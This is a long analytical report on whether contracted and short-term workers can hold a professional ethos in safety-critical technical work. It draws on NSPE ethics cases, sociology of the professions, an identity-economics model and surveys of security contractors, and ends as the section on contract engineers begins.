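# Whether contracted and short-term workers can hold a professional ethos in safety-critical technical work

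## Professions, contracted work and safety-critical work

Contracted workers, meaning people who work for an organisation without being its permanent employees, do much of the technical work that keeps the public safe. Self-employed engineers inspect buildings, agency nurses work in hospitals, and specialist firms test equipment on their clients' premises. Such work is safety-critical when an error or a failure to speak up can cause death, injury or large-scale harm. The question is whether people who work on these terms, and never become part of the organisation's culture, can hold the commitments that mark a profession, such as putting the public's safety before the client's wishes.

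Suppose an engineer on a six-month contract at a chemical plant notices in the fourth month that a relief valve is too small for the vessel it protects. Replacing it requires a shutdown, the plant manager would prefer not to hear about the problem, and the engineer's contract is up for renewal in eight weeks. A permanent employee would feel pressure too, but would also have colleagues, a pension and a future at the plant, which could be reasons either to speak up or to keep quiet.

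The Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American association, decided a similar case in *Knowledge of Information Damaging to Client's Interest* (1976). A manufacturer needed a permit to discharge waste into a body of water and hired a consulting engineer, Doe, to study the effects. Doe concluded and told the company that the discharge would push the water below the legal standard and that fixing the problem would be very costly. The company ended his contract, paid him in full and instructed him not to write a report. Doe then learned that the company had presented data at a public hearing to show that it met the standard. The board held that he had to report his findings to the regulatory authority, even though his contract was over.

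NSPE's *Code of Ethics for Engineers* (revised July 2019) requires engineers to notify their "employer or client", and any other appropriate authority, if someone overrules their judgment in a way that endangers life or property. In a closing note, NSPE adds that the form of a business should not affect whether individuals conform to the code. On paper, then, contracted engineers have the same duties as employees. But rulings and codes that set out these duties are not evidence of how engineers behave. Many people have assumed that hired outsiders do less to meet these duties; the political scientist Samuel Huntington, for example, contrasted the professional officer with the mercenary.

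### What makes an occupation a profession

Sociologists have been trying to define a profession since at least the 1930s, but Evetts (2018), in *Professions in Turbulent Times*, reports that they have never settled what separates professions from other occupations. Four features still come up repeatedly: expert knowledge that takes long training to acquire, some control over who may enter the work, a duty to the public, and a shared identity. Evetts lists similar features, but she treats them as parts of an appealing image and suspects that some may never have operated in practice.

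In engineering, at least, the marks of a profession are connected. The NSPE Board of Ethical Review bases engineers' duty to the public on their greater understanding of technical matters than lay people and on the licence to practise that the state grants them. The licence keeps out unqualified competitors, and in return engineers promise to protect the public.

Muzio, Aulakh and Kirkpatrick, in *Professional Occupations and Organizations*, contrast scholars who see barriers to entering a profession as a public good with scholars who see them as a way for an occupation to protect its own pay and status. They also argue that the corporate frauds at Enron and Parmalat could not have happened unless the companies' professional advisers had at least acquiesced. Training, licences and codes do not stop some members of an occupation from ignoring wrongdoing.

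A permanent job is not among the four marks. Muzio and colleagues count both employed and self-employed people as professional workers, and Muzio and Kirkpatrick (2011), in *Professions and organizations*, describe an Anglo-American tradition that prized the self-employed practitioner's freedom to control the conditions of work. Most professional work now happens inside organisations, but lawyers and doctors in sole practice managed without an employer's culture. However, they probably had returning clients, and colleagues in the same town who would hear about a lapse, which the engineer at the chemical plant may lack.

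Some workers see themselves as professionals without having most of the other marks of a profession. *The Changing Nature of Work* (Barley, Bechky and Milliken, 2017) discusses Galperin's research on tax preparers at American chains such as H&R Block. Most of the preparers work only for the season, have had brief training and are not certified accountants. They still see themselves as professionals, partly because the firms encourage it but more because of their dealings with clients. This is decent evidence that short-term workers can acquire a professional identity. It doesn't show whether a preparer would turn away a client who wanted a false return, which is closer to this report's question.

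Software engineering, which much safety-critical work now depends on, also has only some of the features of a profession. It has expert knowledge and codes of ethics, but in most places anyone may practise without a licence. In 1999 the ACM, a major computing association, withdrew from a joint effort to make the field a profession because it objected to state licensing.

### Three commitments that an observer can check

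A professional ethos is a settled commitment to a line of work's standards and to the people it protects, which a worker keeps even when doing so is to their disadvantage. Others can't observe this commitment directly, but they can infer it from three kinds of conduct.

One part of a professional ethos is keeping to the standard when nobody checks. For example, an engineer at a plant runs the full calculation even though the client would have accepted a rough guess. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) requires engineers to approve only documents that conform to the applicable standards. An inspector can test for this by rechecking work that the engineer didn't expect anyone to look at.

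The commitment in Doe's case is to report hazards even when doing so harms one's own interests. The definition should include that harm because telling a grateful client about a hazard is very weak evidence of the commitment. Under the NSPE code, an engineer whose client insists on plans that break the standards must notify the authorities and withdraw from the project. A contracted worker who withdraws loses the income.

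The NSPE code is less strict about passing knowledge on to colleagues, successors and newcomers. It only encourages engineers to extend public knowledge of engineering and to give career guidance to the young. Its confidentiality rule also covers the technical processes of former clients, which limits what a contractor may carry from one site to the next. A client can block the handover altogether, as happened with Doe, whose findings left the company with him because he wrote no report.

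### Four arrangements

Contracted workers differ from one another about as much as they differ from permanent employees. Cappelli and Keller (2013), in *Classifying Work in the New Economy*, complain that researchers group them under labels like "contingent" or "nonstandard" work, which makes consistent findings almost impossible. They give the example of an American nursing ward, which may have permanent nurses, agency nurses who come for a single shift, travelling nurses who stay for up to a year, and self-employed nurses who carry their own insurance, all reporting to the same manager.

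Cappelli and Keller, following American law, sort work arrangements by who controls how the work gets done. Four of the arrangements matter most for safety-critical technical work. An independent contractor is self-employed and sells a result to the client. An agency worker is employed by a staffing agency but works under the client's direction. A vendor's employee works for a firm that sells a whole service, as when an AI developer buys testing from an outside company. A fixed-term hire, whom Cappelli and Keller call a direct-hire temporary employee, is on the organisation's own payroll, with an end date.

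| Arrangement | Who pays the worker | Who supervises the work | Who trains | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent contractor | The client, under the contract | The contractor; the client specifies only the result | The contractor | The client, on the contract's terms |
| Agency worker | The agency | The client, within limits agreed with the agency | Usually nobody on site; the worker arrives with the skills | The agency; the client can end the assignment |
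| Vendor's employee | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor; the client can end its contract with the vendor |
| Fixed-term hire | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation, often very little | The organisation, which can also let the term run out |

Cappelli and Keller say less about training than about control, so the entries in the training column are based partly on who the employer is. They do say that direct employers can socialise new hires into the firm's norms and values, while a client who tries this with an independent contractor risks legally becoming that person's employer. Some of the distance between contractors and the organisations they serve is therefore the result of legal advice.

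The US Department of Labor announced a new rule on who counts as an independent contractor on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *DOL Finalizes New Independent Contractor Rule* (2026), a client may require a contractor to meet health and safety standards without acting as an employer. Detailed instructions about how, when or where to work may count as an employer's control, even if the client describes them as safety measures. The rule is due to take effect on 22 January 2027, but the final decision still rests with courts and state law, according to National Law Review's *Rethinking the 1099* (2026).

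Contracted work and short-term work also overlap less than one might think. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics measures them separately (*Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements Technical Note*). It calls short-term work "contingent" and defines it as work with no explicit or implicit contract for ongoing employment (*Employed people with contingent and alternative work arrangements, July 2023*). In July 2023, only 4.1% of independent contractors were contingent, compared with 22.5% of contract-firm workers and 54.8% of agency workers (*Employed people with alternative and traditional work arrangements*). Independent contractors are also by far the largest of these groups. By the Bureau's estimates, they make up 7.4% of all American workers, compared with 0.6% for agency workers and 0.5% for contract-firm workers.

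These figures need careful reading because the Bureau asks independent contractors how long their self-employment will last, not how long each contract lasts. An engineer who has worked on six-month contracts for twenty years would therefore not count as contingent. That engineer is new to each site but experienced in the occupation, while a first-year agency worker is new to both, so they would probably behave differently.

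### Holding a commitment, acting on it, and safe work

People who argue about contracted staff tend to treat three questions as one: whether these workers hold professional commitments, whether they can act on them, and whether their work is as safe as that of permanent staff. The answer can be yes to one and no to another.

In the NSPE Board of Ethical Review's *Duty To Report Safety Violations* (1989), the owner of an occupied 60-year-old apartment building was selling it and hired an engineer to check the structure, under an agreement that the report would stay confidential. The structure was sound, but the owner mentioned that the electrical and mechanical systems violated the applicable codes. The engineer realised that the faults could injure the occupants, told the owner so, and put a brief note in the report, but did not tell any public authority. The board wrote that the engineer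 "went along" and found that not telling the authorities was unethical.

The engineer may have gone along because the occupants' safety didn't matter enough to him, or he may have cared about it but believed that the agreement forbade him to speak up. His silence doesn't show which. In the first case a client would need to choose different people, and in the second, to write different contracts. Agreements of this kind are still made. The NSPE Board of Ethical Review's *Confidentiality* (2014) describes an engineer investigating a structural failure who had agreed not to disclose any conclusion about its cause without the client's consent.

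Contracted work may not always make speaking up harder. Cappelli and Keller, drawing on a 2010 study by Osnowitz, write that independent contractors are more likely than direct employees to voice their views, because the client does not direct their work. They call the evidence suggestive, and voicing a view about a project is very different from reporting a client to the authorities.

Whether work is safe depends on more than the worker's ethos. A temporary nurse may care about patients as much as anyone on the ward and still lose two minutes in an emergency because she doesn't know where the equipment is kept. A contractor who cares only about the fee may do safe work because an inspector checks every weld. Outcomes are therefore weak evidence of a worker's ethos.

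### What each kind of evidence can show

Almost every comparison between contracted and permanent staff has to account for selection effects, which are differences between groups that come from who joined them rather than from the effect of belonging to them. Suppose that experienced workers report eight in ten of the hazards they meet and novices report four in ten, whatever their contract. If three quarters of the permanent employees are experienced but only a quarter of the agency workers are, the permanent employees will report seven in ten hazards on average and the agency workers five in ten. A researcher who compared the two averages might conclude that agency work makes people careless, even though the contract had no effect.

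Groups of workers differ in age and in how far they chose their arrangement. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that Americans aged 16 to 24 were four times as likely as older workers to have contingent jobs. In the Bureau's *Preference for arrangement by contingent status and alternative work arrangement* (2024), 80.3% of independent contractors preferred their arrangement, against 48.2% of agency workers. Such differences can also bias comparisons in contractors' favour. If outspoken engineers tend to leave permanent jobs and go independent, a comparison will overstate how much contract work itself makes people willing to speak up.

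Surveys can reach thousands of people and are a reasonable way to ask what workers feel committed to, but a researcher who compares groups at one moment can adjust only for the differences that somebody thought to measure. Survey answers are also an imperfect guide to what people do when a client is angry. Fieldwork gets closer to conduct because the researcher can watch who speaks in a meeting and who stays quiet, but the samples are small and limited to sites that agreed to be observed.

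Experiments deal with selection directly by assigning contracts at random. The groups should then start out alike, so a later difference probably comes from the contract. But an hour in a laboratory with a few dollars at stake only weakly resembles a career, and researchers cannot ethically create a real hazard.

Death and injury rates help show whether contracted workers do the work as safely as permanent staff, which is what patients and neighbours of chemical plants care about. The rates are little evidence of anyone's motives, and because organisations often bring in temporary staff when they are already short of people, those staff may be blamed for harm the shortage caused. Accident investigators can reconstruct who knew what, and when, in more detail than any statistic offers. But they mostly see the days when things went wrong, and without a count of the ordinary days, nobody can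 tell from their reports whether contractors fail more often. Case reports from AI safety work have the same gap. One report can establish whether a contracted tester raised a hazard, but not how common that is.

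## Where theory says professional commitment comes from

Scholars disagree about where a professional ethos comes from. Writers on the armed forces, following Samuel Huntington, think people acquire it by belonging to an institution, which would leave contracted workers without it. Sociologists of the professions think people acquire it from their occupation, whoever pays them. Neither group was thinking mainly of contracted engineers, so their arguments need some adapting.

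### The case against the hired outsider

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Huntington argued that military officership is a profession, like medicine and law. Officers have expertise, a responsibility to society, and what he called corporateness, a sense of being one body distinct from lay people. *Contractors as Military Professionals?*, by Schaub and Franke, quotes his statement that an officer is "not a mercenary who transfers his services wherever they are best rewarded". Huntington held that officers are motivated by love of their craft and a sense of obligation to use it for society's benefit. According to Beavis, a writer on the Australian Army, the head of that army called Huntington's theories "foundational" in September 2024.

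The sociologist Charles Moskos introduced a related theory in *The All-Volunteer Military* (1977). His later *What Ails the All-Volunteer Force* (2001) describes an institution as resting on shared values. Its members follow a calling and are paid by rank and seniority. An occupation rests on the market, so its members are paid for skill and put their own interests before their employer's. Moskos was more worried about soldiers than contractors. He thought the American military had been drifting from institution towards occupation since the draft ended in 1973. By the same reasoning, contractors should be a bigger worry than soldiers on a market wage.

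Neither man wrote an argument about civilian technical work. Applied to it, their views come to something like this:

1. People keep to a professional standard at a cost to themselves only if pay isn't their main reason for doing the work.
2. Contracted workers do the work mainly for pay.
3. A professional ethos forms and lasts only through a long shared life in one body, which trains its members and disciplines them.
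4. Contracted workers don't have that shared life.
5. Professionals serve society through a single master, whereas contracted workers have divided loyalties.
6. Therefore, contracted workers won't reliably keep to the standard when doing so costs them something.

Either the claims about pay or the claims about shared life would be enough to support the conclusion, so a critic has to answer both, as well as the point about loyalty.

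The argument from pay confuses why people take a job with how they do it. A surgeon may have chosen surgery for the money and still refuse to perform an unnecessary operation. Low pay is some evidence of a calling, and Akerlof and Kranton (2005) give an example in *Identity and the Economics of Organizations*. In 1955, civilian executives roughly comparable in rank to Air Force brigadier generals supervised 60% fewer people and earned five times as much. But Akerlof and Kranton also mention Asch and Warner's more ordinary explanation for why military pay varies so little between ranks. Armed forces can't hire senior people from outside, so they have to attract future generals with good starting pay.

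Armies also pay for their members' services. According to Moskos, the yearly cost of an active-duty American service member rose from $29,140 in 1964 to $63,812 in 1999 (both in 1999 dollars), as volunteers replaced conscripts. It isn't obvious that the more expensive volunteers were less committed than the conscripts.

Higher pay also doesn't establish that contractors work mainly for money. Schaub and Franke note that private security firms pay considerably more than the military does for comparable skills, which gives contractors a financial reason to take the job. But most people have a financial reason to work, and it needn't be their main one. Schaub and Franke went on to survey contractors partly for this reason.

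The argument from shared life is much better. Akerlof and Kranton describe the first day at West Point, the American army's officer academy, where new cadets have their hair cut off, put on uniforms and repeat one sentence to an older cadet until they get it exactly right. Four years later, most of them leave as loyal officers. Akerlof and Kranton also cite a study of American combat soldiers in the Second World War, who at first acted bravely to avoid their comrades' ridicule and later adopted bravery as their own standard.

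So a close group can instil a commitment that its members didn't arrive with, and that group need not be the current employer. Schaub and Franke point out that many security contractors are former soldiers who may still feel kinship with their old service, and that some firms train and even indoctrinate their staff. Other firms keep a small permanent core and call up the rest contract by contract, which leaves little opportunity to instil commitment. Schaub and Franke also report that contractors tend to cluster with people of similar background, such as law enforcement or special operations, and are wary of those from other backgrounds. This makes a common identity among contractors hard to form, but it also suggests that their old identities last.

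Moskos himself supplies some evidence that outsiders can be relied on. Before the Gulf War of 1991, the US military sent about 10,000 civilians to Saudi Arabia to help run its logistics. Commanders sent them home for physical and disciplinary reasons at a lower rate than they did soldiers. This is weak evidence about contractors because some of these civilians were probably the military's own employees, and the civilians may have been older and more carefully chosen than the average soldier. People can also stay out of trouble without having a professional ethos.

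The point about loyalty makes sense for armies but very little for engineers. Soldiers have to obey an elected government, and Schaub and Franke are right to be uneasy about armed people who answer to a company's management and shareholders. But under the NSPE code, engineers are meant to divide their loyalties between the client and the public. Akerlof and Kranton quote an Air Force guide's claim that officers who lose faith in the system are placing self before service. With that kind of faith in the plant manager, the engineer at the chemical plant would leave the undersized relief valve in place.

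### The reply from the sociology of professions

The best part of Huntington's argument does not specify which group a professional has to share a life with. In the same year as *The Soldier and the State*, the sociologist William Goode published "Community Within a Community", which describes a profession as a community without a territory. Its members share an identity, values and a language that outsiders only half understand, and few of them leave. The community has power over its members and sustains itself by selecting and training newcomers. None of this requires members to have the same employer, or any employer.

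Moskos also observed that people in an occupation tend to identify with others who do the same sort of work for similar pay, whether or not they are in the same organisation. He saw this as a loss, but for Goode this loyalty to peers is much of what makes a profession.

Eliot Freidson's *Professionalism: The Third Logic* (2001) helps explain why the two sides argue about different things. Freidson distinguished three ways of controlling work. In a market, customers decide what they want and whom to pay for it. In a bureaucracy, managers decide. Under professionalism, the occupation decides who may do the work and what counts as doing it well. The choice between a contractor and a permanent employee is a choice between market and bureaucratic control. Either worker may or may not also answer to an occupation.

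Julia Evetts distinguishes two kinds of professionalism. In occupational professionalism, the occupation itself controls the work through training, colleagues and shared ethics. In organisational professionalism, the employer controls expert work through targets, audits and managers. A permanent employee may get a great deal of the organisational kind and very little of the occupational kind, while the opposite could be true of an independent contractor with a licence and a wide circle of colleagues.

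The English barrister is probably the best example for this side. Most barristers are self-employed and take a fee for each case, so judged by who pays them, they look more like Huntington's mercenary than his officer. Yet a barrister may not mislead the court to please a client. The cab-rank rule also limits their freedom to choose clients, since they must generally accept a case in their field if they are available and the fee is proper, however unpopular the client.

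But barristers, like the sole practitioners of the past, are part of a professional community. They train under an experienced barrister, usually share premises with colleagues, and appear before judges who remember them. Their example shows that workers paid by fee can hold a professional ethos when they belong to such a community, but not that contracts don't matter.

*Boys in White* (1961), by Howard Becker, Blanche Geer, Everett Hughes and Anselm Strauss, studied students at the University of Kansas medical school. The students arrived idealistic, soon found that they couldn't learn everything, and concentrated on working out what the faculty wanted. Their idealism returned in a more practical form as graduation approached. This partly supports Goode, because the students developed a strong shared culture before anyone employed them as doctors. But their behavior depended heavily on their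 situation, and if exams can push idealism aside, a contract renewal eight weeks away might do the same to a worker's professional ethos.

### Employers as the makers of professionals

A good objection to all this is that employers have taken over much of the work of Goode's community. Muzio and Kirkpatrick review research on how large firms now shape the professionals they hire. Big accounting firms teach trainees how to look, deal with clients and keep time, and enforce the lessons through appraisals and mentoring. The largest British law firms have set up their own training, with different content and standards, in place of the broad programme that the Law Society favoured. Muzio and Kirkpatrick also describe John Flood's work on a scheme that in effect lets large law firms regulate themselves through their own internal procedures.

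If firms shape professionals and enforce their standards, a contractor who has never worked in a good firm may have missed much of a professional's education. Professional associations can't be relied on to fill that gap, since Muzio and Kirkpatrick report that large firms have become less responsive to their associations' influence.

This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a degree and a licence are enough. It is less of a problem for contractors than it first appears, because much of what these firms teach has little to do with protecting the public. Learning to dress well and please clients doesn't teach a trainee to refuse a client. Muzio and Kirkpatrick themselves worry that firms may be weakening the meaning of professionalism while continuing to use the word.

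Employees also do not always absorb what their firms teach. In the same collection, Mueller and colleagues studied women accountants at the four largest accountancy firms and found loyalty alongside cynicism and distance. Noordegraaf looked at attempts to make the education of British and Dutch doctors more "organisational" and found that they mainly changed general guidelines and had little effect on practice. Medicine, at least, seems to have kept a good deal of control over how it shapes its members. The objection is therefore stronger for corporate law and accountancy, and probably stronger still for an unlicensed occupation such as software engineering.

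### Could contractors become a profession of their own?

If occupations can form professionals, contractors might build an occupation of their own. Efflandt (2014), a US Army colonel, argues in *Military Professionalism & Private Military Contractors* that armed security firms have begun to do so. He takes his test from the sociologist Andrew Abbott, whose *The System of Professions* (1988) describes occupations as rivals for control over particular kinds of work, or jurisdictions. They compete in the law, in public opinion and in the workplace. One occupation may gain full control of the work, one may become subordinate to the other, or the two may divide the work. In looser settlements, an occupation keeps only control of the underlying knowledge or a right to advise.

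Efflandt finds security firms gaining ground in all three places. By 2009 the American government had 16,263 private security personnel in Iraq and 5,062 in Afghanistan. A 2011 law called for third parties to certify the firms' standards, which moved some authority over training for lethal force away from the military. The press described contractors as front-line warriors. In his abstract, Efflandt concludes that the firms meet Abbott's criteria for an emerging profession, but by the end of the article he is more cautious and calls the final outcome "undetermined".

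Even the bolder claim has little bearing on whether contractors have an ethos, because Abbott's test concerns who gets the work. A group could win a jurisdiction just by being available, and Efflandt thinks something like this happened. The military couldn't meet the demand for forces, and contractors didn't count towards the official limits on troop numbers. He also reports that armed contractors were 1.5 to 4.8 times as likely to be killed in Iraq or Afghanistan as uniformed personnel. They clearly took risks, but we can't infer from these figures whose interests they took them for.

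In *Outsourcing the Profession*, Hedahl, then a US Air Force captain, had already proposed a stricter test, under which a profession must have sole responsibility for its function, have a code of ethics, and discipline its own members. He denies that a former Marine who joins a security company is still a Marine in the way that a surgeon who joins a consulting firm is still a doctor. He argues that a medical board can still discipline the surgeon for her decisions about patients, whereas the former Marine no longer answers to military law. He adds that 30% of the staff at Blackwater, a large security company, had no formal military training anyway.

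Hedahl was arguing against using contractors in combat, but his example of a surgeon is quite a good argument for using them elsewhere. She works for an outside firm and remains a full professional because her occupation can still punish her. By this reasoning, a licensed engineer could do contract work and remain a professional, while an unlicensed tester would be more like the former Marine.

Hedahl's evidence about conduct is weaker. At Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American personnel abused detainees, half of the interrogators were contractors, and by his figures contractors were involved in 36% of the proven incidents. That doesn't show that contractors behaved worse than soldiers, but it doesn't show that they behaved better either, because soldiers who weren't interrogators also took part.

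Another objection concerns contractors' effect on the profession around them. Heinecken argues in *Outsourcing Public Security* that outsourcing affects the armed forces' monopoly over their knowledge and skills, as well as their autonomy, corporateness and service ethic. Hedahl goes further, claiming that soldiers who fight for long periods alongside large numbers of mercenaries become mercenaries themselves. His conclusion follows largely from his definition of a profession, which requires it to have sole responsibility for its function. Many respectable civilian occupations would not meet that requirement.

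A more practical worry is that contracting could also weaken the ethos of permanent employees. If a company hands its junior engineering work to contractors, new engineers may lose the jobs in which they used to learn from older ones. After ten years, the permanent employees may have no more of an ethos than the contractors. A researcher who compared the two groups would then find no difference and might conclude that contracting was harmless.

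### What identity is worth in pay

Akerlof and Kranton, who are economists, put the argument about belonging into a form that allows calculation. Standard models assume that workers like income and dislike effort. Akerlof and Kranton add a worker's sense of who they are, so that the worker's overall satisfaction is

U = ln y − e + I_c − t_c|e*(c) − e|

Here y is income and e is effort. The logarithm means that an extra dollar matters less to a worker with a higher income. The letter c stands for the social category the worker places themselves in, and I_c is the satisfaction of belonging to it. Each category has an ideal level of effort, e*(c), and t_c measures how much departing from that level bothers the worker. Insiders identify with the firm and have high effort as their ideal, while outsiders don't identify with it and their ideal is to do as little as possible, so working hard for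 the firm bothers them.

In the paper, the firm can't see effort and has to base pay on revenue, but the arithmetic is easier if pay depends directly on effort. This example assumes that high effort reduces the worker's utility by 0.3 more than low effort does, and that t is 0.5. Workers choose high effort if the rise in ln y is at least as large as the extra effort, after adjusting for how each choice would make them feel about themselves. I_c doesn't affect the choice because they get it either way.

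| Worker | Smallest rise in ln y that secures high effort | Extra pay needed |
|---|---|---|
| Insider, whose ideal is high effort | 0.3 − (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.15 | About 16% |
| Worker with no identity at stake | 0.3 | About 35% |
| Outsider, whose ideal is low effort | 0.3 + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 | About 57% |

The inputs are invented, but the results come out in the same order for any positive t. If permanent employees are insiders and contractors are outsiders, Huntington is right and careful work costs more to get from contractors.

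Firms may even have a reason to leave contractors as outsiders. Turning someone into an insider costs money, and Akerlof and Kranton expect firms to spend it when effort is important and hard to observe, as it is in much safety-critical work. But a firm has only six months to recover its spending on someone with a six-month contract. Close supervision is the obvious substitute, but in a second version of their model, workers whose supervisors report on them to management come to see themselves as outsiders.

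However, Akerlof and Kranton's own examples don't divide neatly by type of contract. Mike, a steelworker, hates his job and sometimes puts a small dent in the steel to see if it will get by. Shirley runs photocopiers at a Philadelphia law firm but works for a vendor, Reproco. When a lawyer insults her, she keeps her temper because, she says, she is "a Reproco person". The contracted worker is therefore the insider, but she is an insider at the vendor, and staying polite to a client doesn't show that she would report one.

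If the ideal comes from the occupation, employment status no longer affects the model's result. An engineer with an occupational ideal of high effort needs the same 16% at every site, on any kind of contract. Akerlof and Kranton don't work this case out, although they mention a stonemason who takes pride in every job he has ever done.

More importantly, the employer's goals may conflict with the occupation's standards, and strong identification with the employer then becomes a hazard instead of an advantage. At the chemical plant, the careful course is to do the full calculation and report the valve, but the manager would prefer neither. Employees who have adopted the employer's goals now have the low ideal and would need 57% more pay to do the job properly. The engineer with the occupational ideal would still need only 16% more.

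In practice, nobody will pay the engineer extra for an unwelcome report, and the plant may well end the contract. Someone with a t of 0.5 wouldn't report then. A professional ethos therefore requires a t above 1, so that falling short of the standard bothers the worker more than the extra effort does. The more the worker stands to lose, the higher t must be. With the same effort gap of 0.3, an employee who would lose a tenth of their income reports the valve if t is at least 1.35, while a contractor who would lose half needs a t of at least 3.3.

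Suppose both of them care about the standard equally, with a t of 2, but the employee reports and the contractor keeps quiet. An observer would probably conclude that contractors are less committed. The employee can also be the one with more to lose, because a contractor with five clients who pay equally risks only a fifth of their income by upsetting one, while an employee who is fired may lose all of it. Huntington's argument doesn't account for the risk of speaking up.

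### Where the two sides expect different things

A simple gap between contracted and permanent workers wouldn't settle the disagreement, because Huntington's side can attribute it to a missing ethos and the other side to inexperience or the income at stake. The two sides do expect different results when the findings are more specific.

| Comparison | If the organisation forms the ethos | If the occupation forms the ethos |
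|---|---|---|
| Contracted and permanent workers with equal training and experience, when nobody checks | Permanent employees keep to the standard more often | Little difference |
| Occupations with and without licences and long common training | A similar gap between contracted and permanent workers in both | Little gap in the first; weak commitment among contracted workers, and perhaps among employees, in the second |
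| Workers who change employer | Commitment fades and has to form again | Commitment moves with the worker |
| Cases where the employer wants to break the standard | Long-serving insiders hold out best | Those most attached to the employer may be the first to go along |
| Workers who can report a hazard without losing income | Contracted workers still report less | Most of the gap disappears |

The comparison in which reporting carries no penalty is the most useful, because it separates what people are committed to from what they can risk doing. It is also hard to find, since few organisations protect contractors that well. Comparing occupations is easier but less decisive, because licensed occupations differ from unlicensed ones in many other ways.

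Vendors' employees are a test of the view that employers now form professionals. If any decent employer can form them, people like Shirley should resemble permanent employees, and the workers to worry about would be independent contractors who have never spent long inside a good firm. If only the organisation that runs the hazardous plant can do so, vendors' employees should do no better than independent contractors. Heinecken's argument also implies that as an organisation relies more on contractors, the ethos of its permanent employees should weaken too, which can't be tested by comparing workers at a single moment.

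## Surveys of contractors and permanent staff

The case against hired outsiders assumes that they work mainly for pay. The simplest way to check is to ask them, as Schaub and Franke did with 223 American police officers who had worked abroad for private security firms. Other researchers have compared contract and permanent staff in engineering, software, nursing and factory work, but most measured attachment to an organisation, which isn't the same as a professional ethos and can conflict with it.

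### Police officers on security contracts

Schaub and Franke could not survey contractors who were then serving abroad because of contractual prohibitions, so they surveyed members of the CivPol Alumni Association, a non-profit group for American police officers who have worked in countries recovering from war. These officers usually take leave from their police jobs and go abroad on contract. In spring 2009 the association's president emailed all 1,400 active members a link to an anonymous questionnaire. The sample consists of the 223 members (about 16%) who answered every question. More than three quarters of them had advised or trained people abroad, and just under a third had held jobs there that involved fighting or guarding.

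The comparison group was 160 military officers attending residential courses at the US Air Force's Air University in August and September 2008. Most were from the Air Force, and 111 had been in combat. Attendance is a good sign that an officer will be promoted. Schaub and Franke were therefore comparing volunteers from an alumni club with some of the military's likely future leaders, and neither group was a random sample.

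The contractors ranked nine possible reasons for joining a security firm.

| Reason for joining | Ranked in top three | Ranked in bottom three |
|---|---|---|
| To meet new challenges | 74.9% | 4.3% |
| To help others | 64.6% | 11.3% |
| To feel that the work makes a difference | 38.0% | 24.9% |
| To serve the country | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| To earn more than in the previous job | 25.2% | 30.6% |
| Personal growth | 22.0% | 44.0% |
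| Adventure and excitement | 19.1% | 45.5% |
| Better chances of finding another job | 13.1% | 50.2% |
| Travel | 11.3% | 56.6% |

If people had ranked these reasons at random, each would have appeared in a third of the top threes. Money and serving the country each appeared in slightly fewer. Schaub and Franke conclude that neither profit nor selfless service was the main motive, which seems right for this group. But 69% put money in their top six, and some people will be reluctant to rank it first even anonymously. Schaub and Franke report no such ranking from the military officers, so we can't tell whether the contractors cared more about money than soldiers do.

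The researchers see their results as consistent with other accounts of security contractors, including one of a 55-year-old police officer who joined Blackwater for a last chance at something exciting. His account fits the survey's findings about money but not about excitement, which nearly half the respondents ranked among their bottom three motives.

Among the contractors, 46% thought using contractors in combat was compatible with the military ethos, compared with 15% of the officers. About half of the contractors (51.4%) and a third of the officers (32.3%) would regard contractors in combat roles as military professionals. But 78% of the 223 contractors agreed that contractors should never perform certain military functions, and only a fifth thought contractors did their jobs better than uniformed personnel would.

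These opinions are all weak evidence of whether the people who hold them have a professional ethos. A contractor who thinks that only soldiers should fight may still be very conscientious. One officer wrote of having seen too many contractors "get away with killing or beating civilians", which is a serious accusation, but it is partly about the lack of punishment.

Schaub and Franke conclude that armed contractors belong at best to a "semi-profession", because the industry has many separate firms, recruits people from very different backgrounds and gives them little common training. This judgment is about how the industry works, and they could have reached it without asking any contractors about their values. An industry can fall short of being a profession even if many of its workers have a strong ethos that they learned elsewhere.

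### An ethos from an earlier career

These contractors could have learned a professional ethos in earlier jobs. All of them came from law enforcement, and 61.5% had also served in the military. In *Private Guns*, Franke and von Boemcken (2009) used the same survey to study which groups the contractors identified with, asking each person to list up to five groups whose beliefs they shared and which affected how they saw themselves.

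Of the 194 contractors whose answers Franke and von Boemcken compared, 123 named the police or law enforcement as part of who they were, and 66 named the military. Only eight named a private security firm, even though the contractors had a median of three years' experience in the private security industry.

The security contractors in Franke and von Boemcken's survey averaged 4.65 out of 5 on statements about ethical conduct and 4.80 on statements about commitment to doing the job well. If a professional ethos came only from the current employer, these scores should have been much lower. Franke and von Boemcken acknowledge that the contractors' values may come from earlier police or military training. That is more plausible than security firms having instilled them, but it remains a guess because nobody surveyed the officers before they took the contracts.

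The high scores are weak evidence of a professional ethos. One of the ethics statements is that integrity, honesty and fairness are key principles for anyone in the field, and few people would probably disagree, even among those who behave badly. Every respondent in the comparison agreed that they felt personally responsible for how well they did their job, so answers to that question can't distinguish careful contractors from careless ones.

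The contractors' answers about patriotism depended on how the question was asked. When Franke and von Boemcken asked whether security work was a "calling" through which the contractors could serve their country, almost everyone agreed. When the same people ranked their reasons for taking the work, fewer than a third put serving their country in the top three. Both answers may be honest, since people can easily agree with a noble statement without ranking it above their other reasons. The ranking is therefore the better guide to a professional ethos.

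Among contractors who named the police or law enforcement as one of their groups, 59% agreed that one should act only when it is morally right, compared with 34% of the other contractors. One would expect this difference if commitment came from an occupation. However, Franke and von Boemcken compared about 50 statements across three kinds of identity, so some differences would have appeared by chance. The two groups' average scores for ethical conduct were almost identical. Overall, identifying with the police made little difference to the answers, perhaps because everyone in the sample had been a police officer.

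Firms may have sent a sizeable minority of the surveyed contractors abroad without instruction in the rules of engagement, which govern when they may use force. Among those who identified with the military, 73% said that they had received this instruction before going, compared with 83% of the rest. Contractors with good values still need to learn when it is lawful to shoot.

Franke and von Boemcken point out that people's self-image may not match how they behave in the field. The sample is also a problem, because an association that exists to promote its members' achievements will attract people who are proud of their work, and those who completed a long questionnaire may have been the proudest. A contractor sent home for misconduct is unlikely to have joined the association or completed the questionnaire.

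### Contract engineers and their colleagues

Police officers on leave have a career to go back to. The contract engineers in Pearce's *Toward an Organizational-Behavior of Contract Laborers* (1993) were much closer to the engineer at the chemical plant. Pearce compared them with employee engineers in the American aerospace industry, looking at their attachment to the organisation, the tasks they received, and the effect of contractors on the employees around them.

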